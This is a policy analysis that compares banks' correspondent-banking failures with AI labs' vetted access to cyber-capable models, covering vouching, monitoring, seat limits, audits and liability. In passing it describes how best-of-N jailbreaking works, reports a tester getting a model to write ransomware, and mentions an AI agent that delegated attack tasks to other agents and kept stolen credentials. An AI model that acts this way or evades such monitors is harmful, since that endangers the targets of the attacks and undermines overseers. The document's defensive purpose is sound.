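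The splitting also continued. In December 2011, U.S. Bank 1 asked about a shell company (one that exists mainly on paper) and any companies connected to it. The branch's relationship manager mentioned no connected companies, although the owner had three more accounts there. When U.S. Bank 1 refused to handle further payments for the company, the manager replied that the company was no longer a customer. Its owner kept banking at the branch through three other shell companies.

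By mid-2013, U.S. Bank 1 wanted to end the relationship, but it let Danske close the account voluntarily because it hoped to keep Danske's other business. Danske then approached U.S. Bank 3 for a replacement account, saying it wanted to use fewer providers. The branch's head of anti-money-laundering work wrote on the forms that the branch had no high-risk customers and no presence in Russia, and described automated monitoring that did not exist. U.S. Bank 3 opened the account in October 2013, and the branch sent about $3.8 billion through it for non-residents.

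U.S. Bank 3 had later chances to find out. It cancelled a visit to Estonia after a Danske compliance executive reassured it at a meeting in July 2014. That December, it asked what auditors and regulators had found. A branch employee drafted a frank answer, but the same executive cut it down and did not mention a new report in which Estonia's regulator concluded that the branch ignored its own rules.

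After a whistleblower complained in December 2013, Danske's internal auditors needed only a few days with the customer files to confirm that some customers were shell companies with false or missing information. U.S. Bank 3 relied instead on forms and meetings, so its information came from people who wanted the account.

In December 2022, Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud for deceiving the American banks. It agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, with credit for about $850 million in payments to other authorities, according to the Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*. Prosecutors did not charge it under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. Money Laundering Watch's *Factual Statement Is a Tale of Whistleblowing* (2023) presumes the reason was doubt that the law applied to a Danish bank's work in Estonia.

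### HSBC's unexamined affiliate

HSBC Bank USA could have examined its Mexican respondent more easily than most correspondents can, because both banks belonged to the same group. The law makes no exception to due diligence for banks with the same parent company, but HSBC Bank USA's procedures manuals exempted affiliates from at least 2006 to 2010, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012).

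The American bank also gave Mexico the lowest of its four risk ratings until May 2009, although the US State Department had listed the country as a primary money-laundering concern since 2000. The bank's software automatically reviewed wire transfers only from customers in the two riskiest groups of countries and from customers the bank had individually rated as high-risk. As a result, more than 316,000 transfers from HSBC Mexico, worth over $670 billion, received no automated review.

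HSBC Bank USA also gave little attention to cash from Mexico. In April 2006, FinCEN warned banks that drug traffickers were smuggling dollars into Mexico and returning them through financial institutions. That July, HSBC Bank USA stopped its monthly monitoring of the banknotes it bought from affiliates. By the end of 2008, it had bought over $9.4 billion in cash from HSBC Mexico.

Even when the software flagged a transfer, the bank had few people to look at it. In early 2008, four employees reviewed 13,000 to 15,000 alerts a month, or more than 3,000 each. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2012) found that the bank cleared more than 4,000 waiting alerts that year only because it had lowered one country's risk rating.

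Traffickers laundered at least $881 million through HSBC's American bank. The bank failed to monitor $670 billion in transfers, though most of them may have been legitimate. HSBC's parent company knew that its Mexican bank had serious problems and did not warn the American one.

In a separate part of the case, HSBC affiliates left the names of customers in Iran and other sanctioned countries out of payment messages, so correspondent banks couldn't detect those customers by screening the messages for names. As a result, American banks processed about $660 million in prohibited payments between the mid-1990s and 2006.

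HSBC agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion and pay $665 million in civil penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. The department deferred prosecution on conditions that included an independent monitor for five years.

### Deutsche Bank's long patience

Deutsche Bank was a correspondent for Danske's Estonian branch from 2007 to 2015 and cleared more than $267 billion for it. The New York State Department of Financial Services (2020) found that Deutsche Bank had understood the danger early. It rated the branch's risk at eight out of ten in 2007, nine in 2009 and ten in September 2010. It trained the branch's staff, and in 2011 it warned that it might close the accounts.

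After visiting the branch in November 2013, a senior compliance director at Deutsche Bank drafted a memo that found grounds for closing the account. The director does not appear to have sent the memo to anyone while the account was open, and two weeks later argued for keeping the client. Deutsche Bank valued its wider relationship with Danske and believed it could control the risks.

Over the eight years, Deutsche Bank identified 340 suspicious transactions out of about 1.64 million, or one in 4,800. That rate includes only what the bank noticed, so the true share could be higher. At least $150 billion of the money came from Russia and other former Soviet states, often from the kind of customers whose owners the Estonian branch was helping to hide.

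The regulator's order also covers FBME, a bank that operated mainly from Cyprus. In 2007, Deutsche Bank asked who owned one of FBME's corporate customers. FBME replied that it had identified the owner but that Cypriot law barred it from sharing the information without a court order. Three years later, Deutsche Bank had questions about the same company but still kept FBME as a client. The US government eventually determined that the owner was a Russian businessman affiliated with a Syrian research facility that developed non-conventional weapons.

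Deutsche Bank processed more than $618 billion for FBME. It justified the relationship partly by citing the Cypriot central bank's high opinion of FBME's controls. Deutsche Bank decided to end the relationship in July 2014, within three days of FinCEN naming FBME a primary money-laundering concern.

In both relationships, Deutsche Bank gathered useful information but had no policy specifying what risk score, or how many suspicious transactions, should lead it to close an account, so each new warning could lead only to another meeting.

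New York's $150 million penalty also covered Deutsche Bank's handling of Jeffrey Epstein's accounts, and the regulator did not say how much was for each failure. The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* imposed another $186.4 million in 2023, including $46.2 million over Danske's Estonian branch. German prosecutors had closed a criminal investigation in 2020 for lack of evidence, according to Willkie (2020). The regulators' findings support the conclusion that Deutsche Bank's controls were weak, but not that it set out to help launderers.

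### Banks that gave up on whole regions

A correspondent can avoid penalties like these by serving fewer respondents. Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020) note in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* that correspondents have become less willing to accept new respondents and have ended some existing relationships.

The best counts of active correspondent banks come from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks and unrelated to the American export-control bureau with the same initials. For each pair of countries, it counts the banks in one that receive payment messages from banks in the other. BIS's *New correspondent banking data* (2020) found that the number of active correspondents fell by 22% between 2011 and 2019, although the value and volume of payments grew. The decline was 41% in small island states and dependent territories. By region,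 it was largest in Latin America (34%) and smallest in Northern America (13%).

By 2020, the total decline had reached about 25%, according to BIS (2021). The annual series ended with the 2022 data, as BIS's *CPMI quantitative review of correspondent banking data* explains, so it can't show whether the decline has continued since then.

FATF blames low profits, fines and confusion over the rules, but the BIS figures suggest that a reputation for corruption matters too. Most of the places that joined the list of steepest declines in 2019 were small island states and territories with very low scores from Transparency International, which ranks countries by perceived corruption. But small islands also send few payments, so these figures alone can't separate the effect of reputation from that of size.

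The size of a respondent bank's account matters because checking the bank costs money however little business it brings. Suppose a careful review costs a correspondent $60,000 a year, and a Pacific bank's account earns it $40,000. The correspondent would lose money on the account even if the Pacific bank were honest, so the correspondent has no commercial reason to find out whether it is.

The Pacific Islands Forum's *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* warns that Pacific banks now have so few correspondents that the region's financial system is at risk. It names seasonal workers and small businesses among those affected.

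Leaving a region may not remove the risk. BIS warns that payments could become more expensive or move to less regulated channels, and suggests that some may already travel through a third country. If a bank loses its account in New York and sends its payments through a neighbouring bank that still has one, it becomes a nested bank. The New York correspondent then handles the same customers' money but knows less about them.

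### Who might AI labs leave out?

An AI lab's costs are similar. Reviewing a four-person testing firm may take Anthropic almost as long as reviewing a large bank's red team, but the firm pays for far fewer users. Anthropic offers small firms an alternative list of evidence, but the list has a one-year minimum that a business registered six months ago can't meet.

Maintainers of open-source software may have no company to register and nobody to attest to background checks or company-controlled laptops. If they apply as individuals, they can get only the entry tiers, which don't cover exploit development. A lab can still include them, as OpenAI did when it named open-source security teams among its first participants in April 2026.

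Organisations outside the United States have less control over their access. Anthropic reviews every application for its highest tier with the US government, and in June the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access to Mythos Preview while Cisco kept it. An American reviewer might not recognise a Kenyan hospital group's auditor or be able to search Kenya's company register, even if the group has an excellent security team.

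These examples come from the programmes' rules, which can't show how many good candidates the labs turn away or how many never apply. Labs could make this measurable by publishing how many applications they approve and refuse, by country and size of organisation.

Exclusion is less severe than in banking. A maintainer without special access still has the ordinary model, while an island bank without a correspondent may be unable to send dollars at all. But thousands of companies, including some the lab has approved, may run the maintainer's code, and they all remain exposed to a flaw if the one person who could fix it can't investigate it properly.

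Managed services are a partial solution. The Kenyan hospital group could hire an approved security company to test its systems. This would cost the hospital group more than using the model directly, but it would give the lab an option between full access and none.

### Is this really "know your customer"?

In an April 26, 2026 blog post, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a security tester compared Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to the three parts of bank KYC. Banks identify each customer, establish what that customer's normal activity looks like, and examine riskier customers more closely. The tester was approved within days, and Claude Code then wrote ransomware, which the approval was not supposed to allow. This was one person's experience of an early version of the program, months before Anthropic introduced its three tiers.

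The comparison holds for the first and third parts. Anthropic ties access to a verified identity and asks for more evidence when the work is more dangerous.

It is weaker on the second. The post likens Anthropic's filters to a bank's knowledge of what is normal for a customer, but a filter that blocks everyone's requests for ransomware doesn't depend on what one customer usually does. A closer equivalent would be noticing that the bank's red team, which normally tests payment software, had started asking about hospital equipment.

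The post also overstates the law when it says American legislation made banks liable for what malicious customers did with their money. Prosecutors charged HSBC with failing to maintain an effective programme, failing to examine its affiliates and breaking sanctions, but not with the traffickers' crimes.

Ordinary KYC is also limited as a comparison because it covers customers whom a bank checks directly, much as a lab checks a freelancer who shows it a passport. When an employer vouches for Ruth, the lab's position is closer to that of a correspondent bank.

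| In banking | In AI access | Main similarity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondent | Lab | Provides a service to people whom another organisation has checked | Creates the answer itself and can refuse each request |
| Respondent | Approved organisation | Knows the users and benefits from their access | Often has no licence or supervisor |
| Customer using a payable-through account | Employee with a seat | Uses the service directly | Works under the organisation's instructions |
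| Nested bank | Client of a security company | Adds another set of checks that the provider can't see | In a managed service, can't direct the model |

Employees most closely resemble the users of payable-through accounts. Ruth can request an exploit before her manager knows, just as Rosa can write a cheque before the Lima bank knows. Under FATF's standard for such accounts, Anthropic should be able to get the evidence supporting Ruth's place on the team, not just the name of her group.

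But an employer has more control over Ruth than the Lima bank has over Rosa. It gives her a laptop, assigns her work and can dismiss her. This makes the employer better able to prevent misuse, but also more likely to have asked for the work that causes the harm. Banking has no real equivalent to a user that is a software agent, because even a customer's automatic payment has a fixed amount and recipient.

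Onward access resembles nesting only in some cases. The client of a managed service is more like Rosa in an ordinary correspondent account, because the client reaches the model only through the security company's staff. A chat window that lets the client's employees write their own prompts would be much closer to a nested account. The proxy services that mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests were closer still, resembling a respondent that hides a nested bank.

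### What banks have that labs don't

Danske's Estonian branch had a regulator with the power to inspect it, and that regulator criticised its customer checks as early as 2007. The system failed partly because Danske kept such findings from its correspondents. A small testing firm may have no comparable regulator. Even if the customer is a bank, its supervisors may never look at how its red team uses an AI model.

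A licence can also be falsely reassuring, as the Cypriot central bank's praise for FBME was. Dealing with unlicensed firms is therefore less of a disadvantage for a lab than it might seem, if the lab examines their controls itself.

Banks also send payment information in standard fields. A prompt has no standard field for the target's owner or the person who approved the test. Labs could add these fields, but they would also have to check some entries against the original permission, as HSBC's altered messages show.

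A US bank that suspects a customer must report the suspicion to the authorities, who can combine reports from many banks. Banks can also learn from the authorities, as when Deutsche Bank raised the Estonian branch's score to ten partly because of law enforcement enquiries. An approved testing firm generally has no similar duty to report a staff member's strange requests, and a lab that never hears about them can't connect them with anything it has noticed.

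The most important difference is that a lab's mistake is harder to undo than a bank's. A bank can stop a payment before it completes, and authorities can sometimes freeze money still in an account. Once someone has obtained an exploit from a model, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. The lab can still warn the software's maker, which may be able to fix the flaw before an attack.

Money laundering also usually takes many payments. Suppose a launderer moves $1 million a month, and the bank has a 10% chance of catching them each month. On average, the launderer lasts ten months and moves $10 million. If the bank doubles its chance to 20%, the average falls to five months and $5 million. But someone who needs only one exploit has it after the first request. Catching them a month later may deter others or stop a second theft, but it doesn't prevent the first.

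For this reason, a lab has to judge a request before answering it, at least for its most dangerous capabilities, whereas banks usually let a payment through and ask about it afterwards. A lab has an advantage over banks here, because its own model carries out the request and its filters can examine both the request and the answer.

### What labs can learn anyway

HSBC's exemption for affiliates shows the risk of exempting familiar partners from checks. The forum members who reached Mythos Preview in April got in through one of Anthropic's contractors, not through a customer. A lab should apply the same checks to its contractors, investors and long-standing clients as to a stranger asking for the same access. These checks may be faster because the lab already has some of the evidence.

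When a lab removes a user, it should ban the person and not just the account. U.S. Bank 1 thought it had removed suspicious customers, but their owners continued through other companies. After learning this, one of its employees began requiring written confirmation that the owner was gone too. If a lab bans a tester who works for three small firms, it should tell all three, or the tester can continue from another firm's workspace.

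A lab should also ask applicants whether another lab has refused or removed them, and confirm the answer with that lab. U.S. Bank 3 never learned why Danske needed a new account, partly because U.S. Bank 1 let it leave quietly. If labs share such decisions, one lab's mistake could shut a firm out everywhere, so the second lab should ask for the reason, hear the applicant's side and make its own decision.

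Deutsche Bank's experience suggests that a lab should decide in advance how to respond when warnings about a customer accumulate. It might first ask for an explanation, then limit the organisation to less dangerous work, and end its access only if the problem continues. The lab should consider the number of warnings per request as well as the total, because a red team that sends 100,000 requests will trigger more false alarms than one that sends 1,000. These steps would also give the lab an alternative to dropping every small or foreign customer that worries it.

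The rule that a correspondent bank need not check its respondents' customers is harder to justify for the highest tiers of AI access. Respondent banks are usually supervised by a regulator and have too many customers for a second check to be practical, whereas a testing firm may have no regulator and its red team is small enough to check.

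## How can a lab check that the vouching is sound?

A red team of thirty is small enough to check, but a lab can't see evidence for much of what the bank says about it. Anthropic's software can block an API key that lasts too long, and its reviewers can look up a certificate, but neither step shows whether the bank ran a background check on Ruth.

### What a lab can enforce, confirm or only accept

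The table sorts the programmes' main conditions by how the lab knows that a customer meets them.

| How the lab knows | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Its own systems can enforce the condition | Limits on API keys; number of users; no access in the default workspace | Single sign-on for Red; approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber's API; no access in the default project |
| It can confirm the fact elsewhere | Company registration, accreditations, testers' certificates, credits for finding flaws | Company details, through Persona's business check |
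| It has the customer's word | Background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing connections, permission for each test | Each user's need for access, permission to test the target |

A condition can move up the table. For Defense Access, Anthropic's Console accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, so a careless customer can't break its promise about replacing them. Phishing-resistant login could move part of the way if the bank's identity provider confirmed it in every login message, instead of the bank stating it once in an application. Anthropic would still have to trust the bank, but the information would be updated each day.

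Outside evidence is harder to fake, but most of it describes the organisation. A current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an auditor examined how the bank manages security. The auditor may never have looked at the red team, and the certificate would still be valid after the administrator added the thirty-first developer.

A lab could easily check some of the attestations. It could pick one of last month's tests and ask for the written permission. For background checks, it could ask which company carried them out and on what dates, without seeing the results. These requests would catch a bank that had signed the attestations without following through, but they wouldn't expose a skilled forger.

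### Why monitoring conflicts with zero data retention

A lab can also watch what approved users do with the model. Many regulated companies object to this because they want zero data retention, under which the lab analyses each prompt and answer and then discards them. A filter can still block a plainly harmful request, but it can't compare that request with earlier ones.

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. If each variation had a 1% chance, at least one of 300 would get through about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests could not detect the repetition. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec,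 2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Memory also helps the lab spot a stolen login, because the thief's requests may differ from the ones Ruth usually makes.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the company's admission that this would be "unpopular with customers" and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic's willingness to take that risk suggests it thinks the data is useful, but doesn't show how many attacks the policy has caught.

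By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company can keep flagged material for up to two years, even if the customer has a zero-retention arrangement.

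The Cyber Verification Program requires retention from everyone enrolled, with one exception. An organisation that already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the programme without retention for its internal work.

### Two ways to monitor data the lab doesn't hold

Both labs have since built systems that look for patterns across requests without letting lab staff read the content. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a design developed with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs at the largest US banks. If the bank in the example used every option, the design would work as follows.

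1. The red team's prompts and the model's answers go into the bank's own cloud storage, which the bank encrypts with its own key.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials.
3. If they find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses.
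4. The bank's security staff collect the case and investigate it in their own records.

Customers can choose the storage, the encryption key and the fully automated review separately. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage. Some features stop working, such as submitting large batches of requests for later processing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the bank also has to find people to deal with the alerts.

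Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reached public beta in November 2026. Eligible organisations can use it through Anthropic's platform, Amazon and Google, with support for Microsoft Foundry still to come. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own deployment of Claude, the cloud provider runs the monitoring. In early December, the Cyber Verification Program's rules still described the system as forthcoming, so a bank on Bedrock should ask Anthropic whether using the beta is enough to qualify for the programme. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, so some went without this kind of monitoring for months.

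OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed the company's version, Private Safety Processing, on August 19, 2026. Under zero retention, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on its own servers, encrypted with keys only the customer has. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer may share the conversation to appeal. The law requires one exception, for images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

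In August, OpenAI was testing the system with a few customers and planned to start releasing it in September, along with a white paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details weren't public yet. By mid-November, OpenAI generally required the system for Daybreak customers whose API projects use zero data retention. Approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, so those customers have to arrange it separately.

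| Arrangement | Who holds the conversation | Who can read it after a flag | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some platforms | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | In force since June 9, 2026 |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | The customer's staff | Public beta since November 2026 |
| Private Safety Processing, with zero retention | The customer | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | Generally required for Daybreak API projects with zero retention, as of November 2026 |

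Pogorelec reports that Anthropic keeps no copy of the data once it has reached the customer's storage, but Anthropic's general rule lets it keep flagged conversations whatever the arrangement. A customer with confidential data, such as a bank, should have its contract specify which applies before relying on Anthropic's system.

### When the customer reads its own alerts

Sending alerts to the customer works well against an outsider or a single dishonest employee, because a customer such as a bank wants to stop them and can investigate quickly. It works badly if the customer is responsible for the misuse. For example, if the founder of a four-person testing firm is selling exploits, the alert about the sale may go to the founder.

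OpenAI would at least learn that something had happened. Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there", and mentions no similar signal to Anthropic.

Even OpenAI's signal has limited value for a red team, because the team's approved work looks like an attack. As an invented example, suppose the bank's testers and their programs run 100,000 sessions a month, ten of which are misuse. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. A reviewer who can open the conversation can clear a false alarm by comparing the target with the written permission, but one who sees only "exploit development, high severity" can't tell misuse from approved work.

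An alert is more useful when it doesn't fit the approved use. For example, a bank's red team has no reason to trigger an alert about biological weapons. A sudden jump in alerts from one account is also worth asking about, whatever their category.

For the highest tiers, a lab could require the customer to name a person outside the red team to handle alerts, and to report how it resolved each serious alert. The lab could do this without reading anyone's prompts. A firm too small to have such a person could accept ordinary retention instead. This would be a real drawback for a small firm with confidential clients, but otherwise nobody independent would look at a flagged conversation.

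### What a limit on seats achieves

Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of people an administrator could wrongly approve. If we assume that each approved user independently has a 0.1% chance of being unsuitable, the chance that at least one of n users is unsuitable is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n. The last column repeats the calculation for a careless administrator whose approved users are each ten times as likely to be unsuitable.

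| Approved users | Chance of at least one unsuitable user, at 0.1% each | The same chance, at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% | 22% |
| 75 | 7.2% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Under the first assumption, a Defense Access customer with 1,000 users would probably have let in someone unsuitable, while a full red team probably wouldn't have. But how carefully a customer vets each person matters as much as the limit on users, so a careless administrator with 25 seats is a greater risk than a careful one with 75.

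The formula assumes that approvals are independent, which is wrong if one administrator approves everybody. In an extreme case, 999 out of 1,000 administrators never make a mistake, and the other gives every seat to an accomplice. Any particular user still has a 0.1% chance of being unsuitable, but the chance that an organisation has at least one such user is also 0.1%, whether it has 25 seats or 1,000.

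In that case, a lower limit makes a bad outcome smaller, with 25 accomplices instead of 1,000, but no less likely. Real administrators fall somewhere between these extremes. Their mistakes are also related for more ordinary reasons, such as when an administrator trusts a background-check company that misses forged identities.

The limit has other gaps. It counts accounts, so two people who share a login take up one seat. It also caps only the number of accounts open at any one time. If 15% of a 75-person team leaves each year and the bank replaces them all, about 86 people will have had access by the end of the year.

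### Auditing the list of users

An audit could find the thirty-first developer. The lab would choose some of the accounts in the workspace and ask the bank for dated proof, such as an HR record, that each belongs to someone on the named team. No lab is known to do this. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published programme rules describe such audits, though individual contracts might allow them. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* does let a customer audit how OpenAI handles the customer's data, at most once a year and at the customer's expense.

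If only one name on the list is wrong, a small sample will probably miss it. A lab that checks ten of the bank's 31 accounts has a 32% chance of picking the developer. Sampling works better when more names are wrong. If five of 75 users don't belong, a sample of ten has a 52% chance of including at least one of them. For a team of 31, the lab might as well check everyone.

The checks would take the lab a modest amount of time. If each check took an hour, ten a year at each of 200 organisations would take 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job. The bank would also have to spend time on them and share some personal data.

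A dishonest bank would prepare the records in advance, perhaps by backdating the developer's transfer. The lab can make this harder by choosing the names itself, giving little notice and asking for records that predate the audit, such as the staff list from the month of the application. None of this would stop a firm willing to forge everything. But the employer in the example is an ordinary firm whose administrator did a colleague a favour, and its HR records would show the truth.

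### Bringing in an independent assessor

The lab could instead have an outside assessor examine the customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI labs, which would also suit audits of their customers. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels but can rule out significant deception at the highest. The paper considers the highest level beyond current methods for an AI lab, but a bank's user list is far simpler to audit. An assessor with access to payroll, the identity provider and the workspace could compare all three in a day or two.

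Outside assessors already write the SOC 2 Type II reports that Anthropic accepts from in-house red teams, but those reports don't have to cover who has access to Claude. Neither lab is known to send assessors to customers to check their vouching.

Customers would probably have to pay for the assessment, which would be hardest on small firms because it could cost more than the access is worth to them. A dishonest customer would look for a lenient assessor or keep a department with problems out of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and they want findings to lapse once the facts behind them change. For a red team, a new administrator or identity provider would be a sensible reason to reassess.

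Labs may not be in a strong position to demand internal audits from their customers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies and gave seven of them zero for the role of internal audit. The scores measure what companies had promised in writing, so some may have been doing more.

### Making customers report problems

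A customer often learns of misuse before the lab does. The duty in OpenAI's August form to report material changes would cover some problems, but the two labs' published rules for internal use don't require a customer to report a tester who misused the model. Under Private Safety Processing, sharing details with OpenAI is voluntary.

Reporting takes little staff time, but the lab's response could cost the bank much more. Suppose losing the whole team's access would cost the bank $20 million. If the lab suspended the team after every report, reporting would cost as much as getting caught, so the bank would always do better to keep quiet. But if a prompt report led only to the tester's removal and an investigation, at a cost of $500,000, reporting would be cheaper whenever the lab had more than a 2.5% chance of finding out anyway (0.5 ÷ 20).

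A reporting duty needs a promise of leniency for customers that report. A customer that is itself selling exploits won't report anything, so the duty is useful mainly afterwards, when the lab can remove that customer for failing to report without having to prove that it took part.

### Sharing the names of those removed

Labs could share lists of the people and companies they have removed, in addition to the technical indicators that Anthropic already exchanges. No lab is known to share such lists. A shared list would be cheap to run, but mistaken identity could cause an honest tester to lose work everywhere.

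Delegation would also limit the list's usefulness, because a lab that knows Ruth only as an account at the bank has no passport number or date of birth to put on it. If the bank dismissed her for misuse and she joined another approved firm, the second lab would see a new account with a common name. A removed company could return under a new name unless the list included its owners. An individual could use someone else's identity, as the North Korean workers did.

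### Suspending a user, a team or an organisation

Anthropic can suspend organisations that exceed their seat limit, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI can act on the signals from Private Safety Processing.

The lab should match the suspension to the person it suspects. If it suspects one tester, it can suspend that account and let the other 29 keep working, but a dishonest administrator can give the tester another account the same afternoon. If it suspects the administrator, it has to suspend the whole team, because it can no longer rely on any of the approvals. Suspending the organisation makes sense when its officers lied in the application or ignored earlier warnings. This may cut off honest defenders during an attack on the bank, so a lab could leave them Defense Access, which covers incident response, while it investigates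 the red team. A dishonest organisation might then move its work to another approved company or become a client of one.

Zero data retention makes these decisions harder, because only the customer can produce the conversation that would clear the tester. An honest bank may be unable to hand it over if it contains confidential client information, so a refusal doesn't prove guilt. The lab could accept a written finding from an assessor who has read the conversation at the bank, and keep the tester's account suspended until it gets one.

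## Who is liable when a vouched-for user does harm?

Suspending a tester's account doesn't help anyone the tester has already harmed. Suppose Daniel, a genuine member of the bank's red team, uses the lab's model to break into a hospital in California. He copies patient records, demands a ransom and disables the scheduling system for a week. The hospital loses $30 million, and a patient is permanently injured because an operation is delayed too long.

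Daniel can't pay that much, so the hospital's lawyers will also consider claims against the bank, the lab and the cloud company that carried his requests. No court appears to have ruled on whether a lab is liable for a user it accepted because an employer vouched for them. For now, the answer depends on the labs' contracts and on general legal rules, mainly California's in this example.

### What the contracts settle

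Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for "all activity under its account", with no exception for an employee who disobeys orders. If the hospital sued Anthropic, the bank would have to defend the case and pay any judgment (an indemnity), because extortion breaks Anthropic's usage policy.

The bank would also control Anthropic's defence, including the choice of lawyers. That could be awkward, because the bank would owe less if it proved that the claim arose wholly or partly from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement, which the indemnity doesn't cover.

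The list of exceptions doesn't mention negligence, so Anthropic could argue that the bank must pay even if Anthropic was careless. The bank could reply that California courts have often declined to read a general indemnity as covering the protected party's own active negligence. If they couldn't agree, an arbitrator in San Francisco would normally decide.

Each side's liability to the other is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but the limit doesn't apply to indemnities. Suppose the bank pays Anthropic $2 million a year. If a court ordered Anthropic to pay the hospital $30 million and the indemnity applied in full, the bank would owe Anthropic all of it. If the bank sued Anthropic for failing to notice Daniel, it could recover at most $2 million. Anthropic gives customers an uncapped indemnity too, but only for intellectual property claims.

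The limit may be lower still for monitoring, because Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is in public beta and Anthropic caps its liability for beta services at $1,000 or the previous year's fees, whichever is less. A bank that relied on it to catch Daniel might recover at most $1,000 from Anthropic if the monitoring failed to detect him. The Cyber Verification Program's separate terms could also change how liability is divided.

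OpenAI's contract is harder on the customer. The English terms in *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, a Lithuanian version of the August 2026 application form, require the customer to guarantee that its answers are correct "in all respects". The employee who submits the form confirms only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, after reasonable checks, so the customer bears the risk of an honest mistake.

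| Issue | Anthropic's business terms | OpenAI's trusted access terms, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for users | The customer, for everything under its account | The customer, for everything done with approved credentials |
| When the customer must indemnify the lab | Claims over the customer's inputs, or over use that breaks certain rules | Claims over use of the credentials that breaks the terms |
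| Exceptions for the lab's own conduct | Fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law, breach of the agreement | None stated |
| Limit on what the customer may owe | One year's fees, except for indemnities | None |
| What the customer must report | A compromised account or an attack on it | Any suspected use outside the approved purposes |

OpenAI's help page doesn't mention the reporting duty in the last row, but under these terms the bank would have to tell OpenAI about Daniel as soon as it reasonably suspected him.

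Government bodies get an exception if the law bars them from agreeing to indemnify a supplier. The version of OpenAI's general agreement that the US government approved in April 2026 leaves out the customer's indemnity. If Daniel worked for a federal agency, OpenAI would have a much harder time passing the hospital's claim on to the agency.

The contracts treat software agents much like employees. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, make customers responsible for supervising its agentic features and for what those features do on their behalf. If one of these agents broke into the hospital's network while testing the bank's software, the bank couldn't avoid responsibility to OpenAI by showing that nobody had asked for the attack.

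The hospital didn't sign these contracts, so it doesn't have to arbitrate, and their fee-based caps on liability don't limit its claim. The contracts determine which company should ultimately pay, but that helps only if the company has the money. If a four-person testing firm with $400,000 in the bank promised to cover a $30 million judgment against the lab, the lab would still have to find the other $29.6 million.

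### When is the bank responsible for Daniel?

Daniel is the easiest defendant to hold liable. Breaking into the hospital's computers is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which also lets victims sue for certain losses. But the Act doesn't allow lawsuits for negligently designed software, so the hospital would need another legal basis to sue the lab over its safeguards.

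Employers are liable for harm their employees cause within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Deciding whether a crime can fall within that scope is difficult. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), California's Supreme Court held that a hospital was not liable on this basis for a technician who sexually assaulted a patient during an ultrasound examination. The job gave the technician the opportunity, but the assault did not arise from the work.

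Daniel's ransom demand looks similar. The bank gave him access to the model and taught him how the bank's systems work, but he attacked the hospital for his own profit. The bank would have a weaker defence if the hospital were one of its customers and Daniel had attacked the hospital's payment connection to test whether an intruder could reach the bank through it. He would have exceeded his permission while trying to do his job, and a court could well find that this kind of mistake is a normal risk of running a red team.

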